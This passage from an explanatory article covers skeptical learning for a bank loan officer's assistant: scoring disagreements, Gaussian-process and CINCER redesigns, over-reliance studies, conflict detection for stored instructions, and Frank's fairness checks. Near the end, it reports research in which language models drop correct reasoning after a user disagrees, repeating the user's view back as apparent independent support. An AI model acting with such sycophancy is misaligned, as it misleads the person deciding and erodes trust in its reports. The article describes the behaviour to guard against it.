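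This initial silence can end too soon. If the program applies the ratio literally, a single "approve" prediction that matches the officer's label raises the model's accuracy from 0 to 1. A builder can prevent this by treating the starting values as if they came from 20 earlier cases. After five correct predictions, the model's accuracy is 5/25, or 0.2. Alternatively, the program can raise no objections for a fixed number of cases, much as the training stage did in the original algorithm.

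Empirical accuracy also depends on how willing the officer is to change her mind, because she makes the final decision. If she refuses every suggestion, her accuracy stays at 1 however erratic she is, and each refusal lowers the model's accuracy. If the model's accuracy has fallen to 0.6, the disagreement above scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, just too low for the program to ask a question. The program therefore stops asking questions whether the officer is always right or merely stubborn.

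In the Bridget paper, Mazzoni and colleagues define empirical accuracy in words as the same ratio, but their printed formula divides by all past cases. A builder who used this formula after 1,000 cases would score the model's 450 successful "approve" predictions as 0.45 instead of 0.9. A label that makes up 5% of decisions could never score above 0.05, even if the model had never been wrong about it. Bridget also uses a variant called fading empirical accuracy, which gives older decisions less weight.

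### Why the first version was over-confident

The original program used random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a label. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases, and the model's confidence in a label is the share of trees that produce it. A few wrongly labeled cases do little harm because they affect only some of the trees.

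A near-unanimous vote among the trees can be misleading when a case is unlike the ones they learned from. If a tree's last split tests whether debt payments exceed 40% of income, everyone above 40% gets the same label, whether they are at 45% or 400%. Because all the trees learned from the same history, they often give an unfamiliar case the same label.

For the applicant with the single fishing season, 98% of the trees might vote to reject. If the officer approves him and the model's record on "reject" is 0.9, the left side of the original rule is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. The right side is at most 0.2, even if the officer has never made a mistake. The program therefore challenges her, and will challenge her again on the next such applicant.

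Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, warn that such a program may drive users away by continuing to challenge them regardless of their past performance. Asking too little is just as damaging. In the last stage, an over-confident model doesn't ask for labels on unfamiliar cases, so it never learns about them. The fixed stages make this worse, because new kinds of case can turn up long after the stage in which the program asks about every case.

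The skepticism score has the same weakness if its confidences come from an over-confident model. The fishing applicant would score 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.86, much higher than the score for the ordinary application in the previous example. The officer's perfect record barely affects the score, because the formula multiplies it by the model's confidence in her label, which is only 0.02.

### The Gaussian-process redesign

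Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a number for a new case from the numbers attached to similar past cases, and gives a standard deviation for the prediction's uncertainty. The standard deviation grows as a case gets further from anything in the training data.

The program keeps one Gaussian process for each label. In the one for "approve", every past approval counts as 1 and every other decision as 0. A prediction near 1, called the mean, indicates that the officer approved most similar applications. The model's label is the one with the highest mean. If the officer gives a different label, the program challenges her with probability

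Φ((mean for the model's label − mean for her label) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Suppose that the officer rejects three applications that the model would approve:

| Application | Mean for "approve" | Mean for "reject" | Standard deviation | Chance of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like many past ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Φ(2) = 0.98 |
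| Somewhat like a few | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Φ(0.25) = 0.60 |
| Unlike any | About 0 | About 0 | 1 | Φ(0) = 0.50 |

In the last row, both means are almost zero, so the model's choice of "approve" is arbitrary. The program still challenges the officer half the time. That is better than relying on a forest with 98% confidence, but there is no reason to question her when the model has no information about the application. The chance of a challenge can't fall below one half when the two disagree, because the model's label always has the higher mean. A builder who wants no challenges on unfamiliar cases can use 2Φ − 1 instead, which gives 0.95, 0.20 and 0 for the three rows, or block challenges when the standard deviation is above a limit.

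The formula treats the Gaussian processes for different labels as independent, a simplification that Bontempelli and colleagues call "admittedly strong". Even if they are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of each score, but the formula uses the standard deviation of one score. With the larger value, the chance in the first row would be 0.92.

The program draws a random number to decide whether to challenge a disagreement, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on the model in the early rounds. As a result, it may challenge one rejection but not a nearly identical one. The random draw also helps with evaluation, because the bank can compare the outcomes of disagreements that went unchallenged by chance with the outcomes of those that were challenged.

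The redesign has no separate stages and no separate record of the user's accuracy. Before any challenge, it decides whether to request a label, and it requests labels more often when the model's predictions are less certain. The loan officer labels every application in the human-in-command phase, so only the challenge rule matters there. Updating also takes less computation. With ten times as many stored cases, an update takes about 100 times as long, compared with 1,000 times for a Gaussian process that recalculates everything.

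### Tests with 10% and 40% wrong labels

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the redesign on artificial data points from six clusters, each with its own label. A simulated user gave the wrong label 10% of the time in one set of runs and 40% in the other. Unlike the students in the 2019 simulation, this user could also answer a challenge wrongly, at the same rate, but only if the first label was wrong. The points arrived either in random order or one cluster after another, which kept introducing new labels.

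The researchers compared the redesign with the random-forest version and with two Gaussian-process programs, one that never challenged the user and one that challenged every label. The forest did about 5% better than the redesign when 10% of the labels were wrong and the points arrived in random order, but it failed in every other condition. When tuned to match the redesign's F1 score, it asked for a label on almost every new point. When limited to the same number of questions as the redesign, it soon became over-confident and stopped asking. It did worst when the clusters arrived in sequence, because it became confident after receiving mostly one label.

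The redesign always did better than the program that never challenged, but it asked 10 to 20 extra questions. Its F1 score almost matched that of the program that always challenged when 10% of the labels were wrong, and was close when 40% were wrong. A 40% error rate is extreme, since labels with two options carry no information when half of them are wrong. The 10% runs are more relevant to a loan officer, and the older method did better in the easiest of those.

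The task on the recorded data from the 72 students was to predict whether each was at home, at the university or elsewhere. The redesign issued only about 15 challenges. Its predictions kept improving until about the 200th reading, while the forest's stopped improving at around the 70th.

The doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild* (Bontempelli, 2024) adds two methods to the redesign. One supports a challenge with past examples, and the other detects drift and asks the user what has changed. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of the redesign with real students.

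Other researchers simplified the score by leaving out past performance. Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, describe the most common measure of suspicion as the probability of the model's label minus the probability of the user's. For the application with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, that gives 0.6. The measure is easy to compute, but the program needs another rule to keep it from questioning decisions on the first day, and its probabilities must be well calibrated from the start.

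### Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how confident the model must be before the program questions the officer. With two labels, the minimum confidence is

(threshold + her empirical accuracy) / (model's empirical accuracy + her empirical accuracy)

If the model's empirical accuracy is 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Threshold | Minimum confidence if her accuracy is 0.7 | Minimum confidence if her accuracy is 1 |
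|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The model's preferred label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a minimum of 0.47 excludes no disagreements. Mazzoni and colleagues used 0.05 in experiments with Frank to increase the number of objections. In one simulation of credit decisions, the user copied the labels of similar past cases and disagreed with the model on about 23% of applications. Frank objected to 98% of those disagreements. A threshold that low helps researchers test how people respond to objections, but it filters out few disagreements.

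Most of the assistant's objections can be false alarms even when its model is good. Suppose the officer decides 1,000 applications and departs from her usual standard by mistake on 50. If the model predicts her usual label 90% of the time, it disagrees with 45 of the 50 lapses and with 95 of the other 950 decisions. Only 45 of the 140 decisions it disagrees with, or 32%, are lapses. If the model is right 95% of the time, the share rises to half.

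Whether 32% is enough depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $400 and a question takes up $2 of the officer's time. When questioned, she corrects half of her lapses, but she also gives up 10% of her sound decisions. If q is the probability that a disagreement is a lapse, a question pays off when

q × 0.5 × $400 > (1 − q) × 0.1 × $400 + $2

which holds when q is above 17.5%. If she never gave up a sound decision, the break-even point would be 1%. If she gave up 20% of them, it would be 29%. In this example, her time hardly matters. The threshold depends mostly on how easily the program talks her out of a correct answer, and a builder who counts only the minutes spent will set it far too low.

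The builder has to estimate the probability of a lapse at each skepticism score, because the score isn't itself a probability. The second readings used to tell lapses from changes of mind can provide the data, if they include disputed applications on which the program didn't question the decision. Sorting the results by score gives the share of lapses at each level, and the builder should set the threshold at the lowest score where that share passes the break-even point. The bank may want a different threshold for each label, because approving a bad loan can cost it the whole amount, while rejecting a good one costs it the interest and leaves an applicant without a loan.

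### Questioning at once or in batches

The program can raise an objection as soon as the officer enters her label, or save the day's objections for a single review. An immediate objection breaks her concentration, but it reaches her while she still remembers why she decided as she did. It also lets the model learn any corrected label before the next application.

Zhang and colleagues ran their algorithm at the end of each day. They expected that students with imperfect memories would often give a more cautious, general answer when challenged, such as "in a vehicle" instead of "on a bus". Memory is less of a problem for a loan officer, because she can reopen the file. A daily batch also lets her see related objections together. If five of them concern applicants who have just changed jobs, she may notice that she has changed her standard, which would be harder to see if each objection interrupted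 her separately.

When the officer reviews disputed cases in batches, the bank must hold the decision letters until the review is over, and the program must keep those cases out of training until she has settled them. Otherwise the model will train for the rest of the day on labels that she may withdraw in the evening.

There is little direct evidence on which arrangement works better. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuang and colleagues in which people evaluating the usability of software received suggestions before, during or after a possible problem. The timing did not significantly affect the quality of their analysis, but they preferred suggestions immediately after the problem.

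### Help on request or unprompted

A program could also wait until the officer asks for its opinion. Luo and colleagues compared help on request with unprompted help in an online experiment with 66 people. The participants played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to clear a path for a red one. One group of 22 had no help. A second group could press a button to have an AI assistant make some of the moves. In the third, the assistant stepped in whenever a player had been idle for a length of time the player had chosen beforehand.

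Each puzzle started with a budget of $3. Every second cost 1 cent and every move by the assistant cost 5 cents, and participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus. The assistant always played the shortest solution from the current position, so the two kinds of help differed in timing but not in quality. Everyone solved two puzzles alone and then five under their assigned condition.

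The three groups made similar progress. Players with an assistant wasted fewer moves, but the help cost money, and the group with the timer finished with less of its budget left than the group without help. On a seven-point scale, players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 5.0 with the timer and 4.1 with the button, and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8 and 3.8.

Neither difference was statistically significant without adjustment (p = 0.097 and p = 0.063). Both became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often players had used help (p = 0.028 and p = 0.040) or for their progress through the puzzles (p = 0.039 and p = 0.034), but not when they adjusted for the remaining budget. Ratings of competence, clarity and teamwork did not differ significantly under any adjustment. The type of help may have influenced how often people used it, so the adjusted figures are hard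 to interpret. The experiment gives weak evidence that people like unprompted help more, and no evidence that it improves their results.

Preferences also varied with how people worked. Among the players who had no assistant, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would want help only on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help after failed attempts. Loan officers who follow a settled routine may resemble the planners and resent interruptions.

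A player who is stuck on the puzzle knows it and can press a button for help, but a loan officer who overlooks an applicant's eight years in the same job doesn't know she needs help. Only an unprompted question can catch that lapse. Help on request suits applications she already finds difficult, so a program can offer both kinds of help. Like the timer, it can also let the officer adjust how readily it interrupts, within limits the bank sets.

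### How early mistakes persist

Skeptical learning accepts the person's decisions most readily at the beginning, when the model has nothing to compare them with. If she makes the same mistake repeatedly in the first weeks, the model learns it as part of her policy, a problem called early-decision bias. Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, trace this bias to earlier methods, which recheck only new examples that look suspicious. If a wrong label gets past this check, it stays in the training data and those methods never check it again.

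Suppose a new officer misreads a field on the form and mistakes self-employed applicants' yearly profit for their turnover. She deducts their expenses a second time and rejects 12 applicants who should have had loans. Then a colleague explains the field, and she approves the next similar applicant. The model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9. If both empirical accuracies are 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the program questions a correct decision. It can cite the 12 applicants she wrongly rejected to support the objection.

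If she accepts the program's objection, the program stores a thirteenth wrong rejection and the model's empirical accuracy rises. If she keeps her decision, the model changes only slowly. A model that followed the majority of similar cases would need 12 approvals to reach a tie, so she might have to overrule a dozen objections before they stopped.

The opposite effect is harder to notice. If nobody explains the field, the model's predictions match the officer's wrong rejections, so the program doesn't challenge them. A similar pattern appears in the Trento data, where the least reliable students tended to answer "home" or "university" even when they were travelling. A model trained on their unchallenged labels recognised only 13% of the readings taken on the move. Skeptical learning raised that to 30%, but a model that always received the correct labels reached 96%. The simulated students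 corrected every mistake that the program challenged, so most of the remaining gap comes from mistakes it never challenged or challenged too late.

Gaussian processes don't solve this, because their standard deviation reflects how many similar cases the training data contains. It is small wherever the officer has made the same mistake many times. The artificial tests with 10% and 40% wrong labels don't address this either, because their errors were random and partly cancelled out.

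A longer period of silence at the start helps only with random errors, and it gives a systematic mistake more time to enter the data. Starting the model on old applications that several experienced officers have reviewed protects better against such mistakes. The builder can also train a second model without the first month's decisions and list the recent applications on which the two models disagree. If most of those come from self-employed applicants, someone should look at how the officer handled such applicants at the beginning.

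The user also needs a way to correct old labels. Teso and colleagues have the program show the user a stored example that contributed to the new label being flagged, so that the user can correct the example instead. In the case of the misread field, the officer would see one of her 12 early rejections, recognise the mistake and change it. The program should then show her the other 11, because correcting a single label would barely change the model's prediction.

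## Presenting the disagreement: suggestions, examples and reasons

Once the skepticism score passes the threshold, the program has to show the loan officer the label the model predicts. It can also add material to help her judge whether that label or her own is wrong.

### Five ways to question one rejection

In the first example, the officer rejected an applicant with $4,000 in monthly income, $1,500 in debt payments and a new job, while the model gave "approve" a probability of 0.85. The program could respond in any of these ways:

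| Form | What the officer sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alternative | "Suggested label: approve (85%)" | Only the application itself |
| Rule | "Debt payments are below 40% of income (here 37.5%) and there are no missed payments in six years: approve" | Whether she accepts the rule and whether it fits this applicant |
| Similar past cases | Nine approved applicants with similar incomes and debts, two of whom had just changed jobs | Whether they resemble this applicant in the ways that matter |
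| Counter-example | One application she approved in March, with an income of $4,100, debt payments of $1,600 and a new job: "Is either label wrong?" | Both decisions |
| Comments on her reasoning | Her own note, "new job, income not secure", followed by "The note does not mention six years without a missed payment" | Whether the missing fact changes her mind |

An alternative decision shown without an explanation is the quickest to read, but she can only trust it or start again from the beginning. A rule gives her a claim to test, though it may only approximate a model built from hundreds of decision trees. Similar cases are easy to understand, but it is also easy to select them unfairly. Nine approvals of applicants like this one are weak evidence if she also rejected seven, so the program should show both counts. Reasons can also make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. *AI, Help Me Think—but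 for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which explanations increased over-reliance.

### CINCER: a past case that may itself be wrong

CINCER, the program by Teso and colleagues, shows the user a stored example behind an objection. It measures suspicion as the difference between the two labels' probabilities, here 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If the difference exceeds a threshold, CINCER shows the new case next to the past case that most supports the model's prediction. The officer can correct either label or both, and the program then retrains the model.

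The direct way to find that case is to delete each past decision in turn, retrain the model without it, and measure how much the probability of the officer's new label rises. If deleting the March approval raises the probability of "reject" from 0.15 to 0.19, and deleting any other decision raises it by less, the March approval is the counter-example. But with 5,000 stored decisions, this method would require retraining the model 5,000 times for every objection.

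Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Each stored case pulls the model's internal numbers, its parameters, towards values that would predict its own label better, and training ideally ends when the pulls balance. Removing a case upsets the balance, and the parameters shift. They shift further if the case pulled hard, and less if the remaining cases hold them firmly in place. The measure of that firmness is called curvature. CINCER gives each past case the score

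score = −(pull of the new label) × (inverse of the curvature) × (pull of the past case)

Each pull is a list with one number per parameter, and the curvature is a matrix. The score is high when the past case pulls against the officer's new label.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The new "reject" pulls the first by 1 and the second by 2. Past approval A pulls them by −3 and 0, and past approval B by −1 and −2. Without the curvature, A scores 3 and B scores 5. If the other cases hold the second parameter four times as firmly as the first, that parameter's contribution to each score shrinks to a quarter. A still scores 3, but B falls to 2, so the program shows A instead of B.

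Teso and colleagues prove that, for classifiers trained with the usual error measure, this score also ranks past cases by their influence on the model's prediction. The case that best explains the objection is therefore also the one most worth correcting if its label is wrong.

The curvature estimate was unreliable in practice. The calculation assumes that training has reached a point where every small change to the parameters increases the error. Neural networks rarely reach such a point, especially if training stops early, and wrong labels distort the curvature further. The estimated curvature can then be negative in some directions, which makes the ranking unstable.

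CINCER replaces the curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter and pair of parameters. This matrix resembles the curvature when the model fits the data well, and it is never negative in any direction. The full matrix is too large for most networks, since a network with 10,000 parameters would need a matrix with 100 million entries, so Teso and colleagues calculate it only for the last layer, a shortcut they call Top Fisher.

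CINCER also considers only past cases whose stored label matches the model's prediction. The officer who rejected the new applicant therefore always sees an approval, and can read it as support for the objection. But the most influential case may be unusual and look nothing like the new one. A builder can limit the search to similar cases to make the comparison easier to follow.

#### Experiments with 20% wrong labels

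Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five public data sets, covering personal incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random and set the suspicion threshold at 0.2. Each model started from 100 or 500 examples, some of them mislabelled.

CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than two alternatives and made better predictions. One alternative was ordinary skeptical learning, which rechecks only the new label. The other was a version of CINCER that deleted the counter-example whenever the user confirmed the new label. CINCER detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the alternatives. Only about 5% of its questions concerned a pair in which both labels were right. It corrected roughly two new labels for every old one.

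Showing the most similar past case always led to worse predictions than showing the most influential one, as CINCER does. This was true even on the income data, where both methods corrected the same number of labels, so the labels CINCER corrected must have affected the model more.

The experiments used random errors and no live annotators. When one label in five is wrong, a conflict between two cases usually means that one is mislabeled. But the loan officer's two decisions may both be right, perhaps because she changed her standard after March or because the new file contains a forged letter. The screen should let her keep both labels and record why. Otherwise she may change a sound approval just to end the conflict.

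### Recommending a decision or commenting on a plan

Reicherts and colleagues compared an assistant that makes recommendations with one that comments on the user's own plan. They asked 21 people, 18 of whom had experience with exchange-traded funds, to invest for a cautious 40-year-old on a simulated trading platform with 31 funds. Participants first built a portfolio alone and then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order. Both assistants used the language model GPT-4o, and participants could consult each only once.

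RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. ExtendAI required participants to write down their intended trades and reasons, then returned the text with comments in bold, for example on overlapping investments. It was instructed to avoid recommending specific funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades that followed a recommendation or departed from the initial plan | 45% | 23% |
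| Average increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

Participants spent almost half their time with ExtendAI writing their reasons. ExtendAI improved the spread across countries slightly more, while RecommendAI improved the balance across industries slightly more. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The results don't establish that either assistant leads to better portfolios.

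With RecommendAI, 86% felt confident beforehand but only 43% were satisfied afterwards, while the two figures were equal with ExtendAI. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on RecommendAI's recommendations, or felt less responsible for the decisions and blamed the assistant when the results were poor.

The interviews showed that specific recommendations were easier to act on but left participants less room for their own thinking. Comments tied to their plan were easier to check, but some participants wanted fresher ideas. Participants who were still undecided found ExtendAI's comments useful, while those who already had a finished plan tended to dismiss them. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy.

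This is awkward for skeptical learning, because the officer has already chosen a label when the program flags a disagreement. The program can't comment earlier without giving up her independent first answer. But it can treat that answer as provisional and prompt her for a one-line reason only on disputed applications. Writing a full rationale took participants more than eight minutes on average, which is far too long to require for every loan.

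### Recommendations and continuous hints for pilots

An assistant can also avoid a late verdict by supplying information before a decision is needed. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When an emergency occurred, each pilot had to choose an airport to divert to. A tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying times and expected fuel on arrival.

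Eight pilots used the plain table. Another eight received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third group received continuous support, with yellow and red highlights marking possible problems at each airport during both normal flight and the emergency, but no recommendations. The last group had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. A hand-tuned scoring formula produced the recommendations.

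Every pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of Hamburg airport. Almost everyone chose the same airport in the first two emergencies, whichever version they used. In the third, the program recommended Hanover, an obvious alternative with good connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the program didn't account for traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic themselves.

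| Support | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations differed significantly from the group with the plain table (p = 0.02). The study provides much weaker evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations, since the same one-sided test on 6 of 8 and 4 of 8 gives p = 0.30.

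The highlights could mislead pilots too. The program marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots considered the runways safe, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red had made him look more at Hanover. A loan program that highlights "new job" in red would push the officer towards rejection, even without suggesting a label.

Recommendations didn't save time compared with highlights. After the engine failure, all three AI versions were faster than the plain table, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both, though the 85-second difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many had already prepared a plan during normal flight, so they used the recommendation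 as confirmation and had less to check. When Hamburg closed, nobody was under time pressure and the versions did not differ significantly.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having the relevant information in one place. Seventeen liked the recommendations or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of them accepted the highlights in principle, although some disagreed with particular ones.

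*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) draws on both studies to argue that an assistant should help with the hardest part of the person's work. For pilots, this was gathering information from many sources. For experienced stock investors in an earlier study, it was sticking to a strategy when the market moved. A chatbot helped the investors by asking questions that led them to reconsider points they had neglected. The loan officer's difficulty is more like the investors', so a program could ask "Does the job change matter after six years of regular payments?" before it shows any suggestion.

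### Learning to guide and choosing when to inform

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, make this kind of support a training goal. They point out that in learning to defer, the expert may rely too much on the machine's decisions and gets no help with the cases it passes on. In learning to guide, the machine provides useful information and the person makes every decision.

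Banerjee and colleagues' program, SLOG, uses a small amount of human feedback to adapt a general language model to write such guidance. They report promising but preliminary results on a medical diagnosis task. For the loan applicant, the guidance might describe the stability of the new employer and the payment history without proposing a label. The choice of what to include can still favour one answer, as the red runway highlights showed.

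Even neutral information can distract or confuse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, train a program to decide when showing it will help. They define the value of information for a case as

value = (chance of a human error without the information) − (chance of a human error with it)

If a bank is willing to show extra information on 20% of applications, the best policy is to choose the 20% with the highest values and leave out any whose value is negative.

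The program estimates the chance of error with and without the information separately for each correct answer, because information can prevent one kind of mistake and cause another. Suppose 70% of applicants with certain features would repay. Without a credit report, officers wrongly reject 10% of those who would repay and wrongly approve 40% of those who wouldn't, so their chance of error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19. With the report, the two rates become 5% and 45%, and the chance of error falls to 0.17. The report therefore has a value of 0.02, even though it makes officers worse at spotting bad loans. A bank that loses more by approving a bad loan than by rejecting a good one should weight the errors by cost.

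To train the program, at least two people must decide each case, one with the information and one without. The correct answers must also be known, which in lending is as much of an obstacle as it is for learning to defer. If the estimates are poor, the program may do worse than one that never shows anything, but Giacchetta and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse. If the estimated values have a typical error of 0.05 and the program shows information on a quarter of cases, the error rate can rise by at most √0.25 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points.

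In two user studies, the learned policy matched or outperformed letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. A further analysis suggested that people followed advice less when the program supplied it automatically than when they had requested it. Objections in skeptical learning are always unrequested, so an officer may discount them even when they are right.

### Language models, stored instructions and the final say

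When the assistant is a language model, the officer can also tell it her policy in words. She might store 30 instructions, including "Do not count a job change against an applicant with a clean payment record". In April, after the large employer closes, she adds "Reject anyone who changed jobs in the past six months". The two instructions conflict, and the outcome of every later application from someone with a new job and a clean record will depend on which one the model follows.

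*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SemanticCommit, a program that detects conflicts between a new instruction and stored ones. It first links the people, things and ideas mentioned in the stored instructions into a network, which it uses to find the instructions related to the new one. A language model then classifies each of these as a direct conflict, a possible conflict or no conflict. The program highlights direct conflicts in red and possible ones in pink, with reasons. The user can check for conflicts without changing anything, or ask for proposed edits and then accept, revise or undo them.

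Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 30 to 65 items, including coding rules and the stored memories of a financial adviser program. The method found 1.6 times as many true conflicts as a language model that read the whole list at once, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct. They chose this balance because early users regarded missed conflicts as disastrous and false alarms as easy to dismiss. The balance makes sense for checking a standing instruction, which may affect hundreds of loans, but it is poorly suited to questioning individual decisions, because each false alarm might lead the officer to change a sound decision.

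In a user study, 12 people added new information to two lists of 30 items, using SemanticCommit for one and ChatGPT's Canvas editor for the other. In 18 instances, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of those participants accepted the result without further checks. Six people always began with SemanticCommit's conflict check, and five of them then made only local edits. Nine people said SemanticCommit gave them more control. Participants did not report a significantly higher workload from the extra review steps, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

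Developers' behaviour guidelines also affect how a language model handles disagreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, and cites the value of human autonomy as its reason. In an earlier edition of the rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to make models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and to prevent serious harm to users or others.

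In the loan officer's case, the assistant should be useful and prevent harm, which are reasons to raise a doubt, but the chain of command and respect for her autonomy are reasons to let her decide the label. A bank can accommodate both by instructing the model to state one objection with its evidence and then record whatever she confirms.

The assistant can accept the officer's decision without agreeing with it. In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) cite research in which language models abandoned correct reasoning after a user disagreed, a tendency called sycophancy. If the officer replies "I still think the income is too uncertain", the model may switch to giving reasons for rejection. She would then see her own view repeated as if it were independent support. To guard against this, the program can save the original objection and its evidence outside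 the conversation and display them unchanged beside her final decision.

### Keeping explanations consistent over time

An assistant that questions the officer's consistency will lose credibility if its own reasons conflict. Suppose it supports an approval in March because the applicant's debt payments are below 40% of income, then in June suggests rejecting an applicant whose payments are at 35%. Both suggestions may be reasonable, since the June applicant has missed several payments, but the assistant did not say in March that missed payments mattered.

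Dix and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. A decision can contradict an earlier explanation, or two explanations for the same decision can contradict each other. Both can occur even if the model never changes, because many explanations apply only to cases close to the one they describe. Incremental learning adds another source of conflict, because an update can change the label or the reason given for the same application. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* warns that explanations that change suddenly or contradict earlier ones may become less useful, even if the predictions remain accurate.

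Dix and colleagues propose four remedies, which they have not tested:

- Highlight the conflict: "The March suggestion gave a different reason. This case is different."
- Explain the conflict: "The March applicant had no missed payments. This one has four."
- Constrain the model by training it on artificial cases that follow the earlier explanation.
- Ensure consistency by storing each explanation as a rule and applying it, in place of the model, to every new case close enough to the original.

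The highlighting remedy resembles a check in Frank, which compares a person's new label with stored rules. The last two remedies can preserve a mistake. If the officer once rejected self-employed applicants because she misread a form, a stored rule would keep producing the same bad reason even after she corrected the labels. Stored rules can also overlap and give different answers, so the builder needs a way to choose between them.

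Highlighting or explaining the conflict therefore suits the human-in-command phase better, because the model can keep learning from the officer's corrections. The program needs to save each explanation with its date and model version. After an update, the builder can rerun a fixed set of old applications and count how often the reason changed but the label did not. If the count is high, the officer may be getting a different account of her own policy each week.

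## Adding outside rules, fairness checks and a supervisor

Skeptical learning compares the loan officer's decisions only with her other decisions, so it can't catch an officer who is consistently wrong or unfair. To catch that, the program needs a standard that doesn't come from her own decisions.

Frank, which Mazzoni and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2024, is the fullest attempt to add outside checks. It uses a model whose reasoning people can read, and it adds three checks to the skeptical check. One is based on a supervisor's rules, and the other two are based on measures of fairness.

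### Frank's four checks

Frank applies its checks in this order:

1. A supervisor, such as the bank's head of credit, writes rules in advance, for example "Reject if debt payments exceed 60% of income". If the officer's label breaks a rule, the rule's label replaces hers.
2. Frank looks for an earlier case that is nearly identical to the new one, such as an applicant with the same finances but of the other sex. The two must have the same label, so if they differ, one has to change.
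3. If the skepticism score is above the threshold, Frank suggests the model's label. The officer may refuse.
4. From time to time, Frank compares how often two groups of applicants have received the favourable label. If the gap is too large, the officer has to relabel some of her decisions.

Users can refuse only the skeptical check. Frank makes the other checks compulsory to protect against users who act in bad faith, such as an officer who dislikes a group of applicants and declines every suggestion that would help them. She can ignore the model, but she is still bound by the supervisor's rules and the two fairness checks.

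This protection has gaps. A supervisor can only write rules for abuses that someone has foreseen. If the officer wants to exclude one district, the equal-treatment check detects this only if the files contain a nearly identical case from another district, and the group check detects it only if the builder set the program to compare districts. Mazzoni and colleagues did not simulate a bad-faith user, so their experiments don't show how well the safeguards work against one.

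### Calculating the discrimination score

For the group check, Frank uses a discrimination score, which is the difference between two approval rates:

discrimination = share of the favoured group approved − share of the other group approved

A score of 0 means that both groups have the same approval rate. Suppose that the officer has decided 100 applications, 60 from men and 40 from women:

| | Men | Women |
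|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 36 of 40 approved (90%) | 9 of 10 approved (90%) |
| High debt | 6 of 20 approved (30%) | 9 of 30 approved (30%) |
| All applicants | 42 of 60 approved (70%) | 18 of 40 approved (45%) |

The score is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. If the bank tolerates a gap of up to 0.10, she fails the check. Yet she approves men and women at the same rate at each level of debt. The gap exists because three-quarters of the women have high debts, compared with a third of the men. She could therefore fail the check even if she treated every pair of similar applicants alike.

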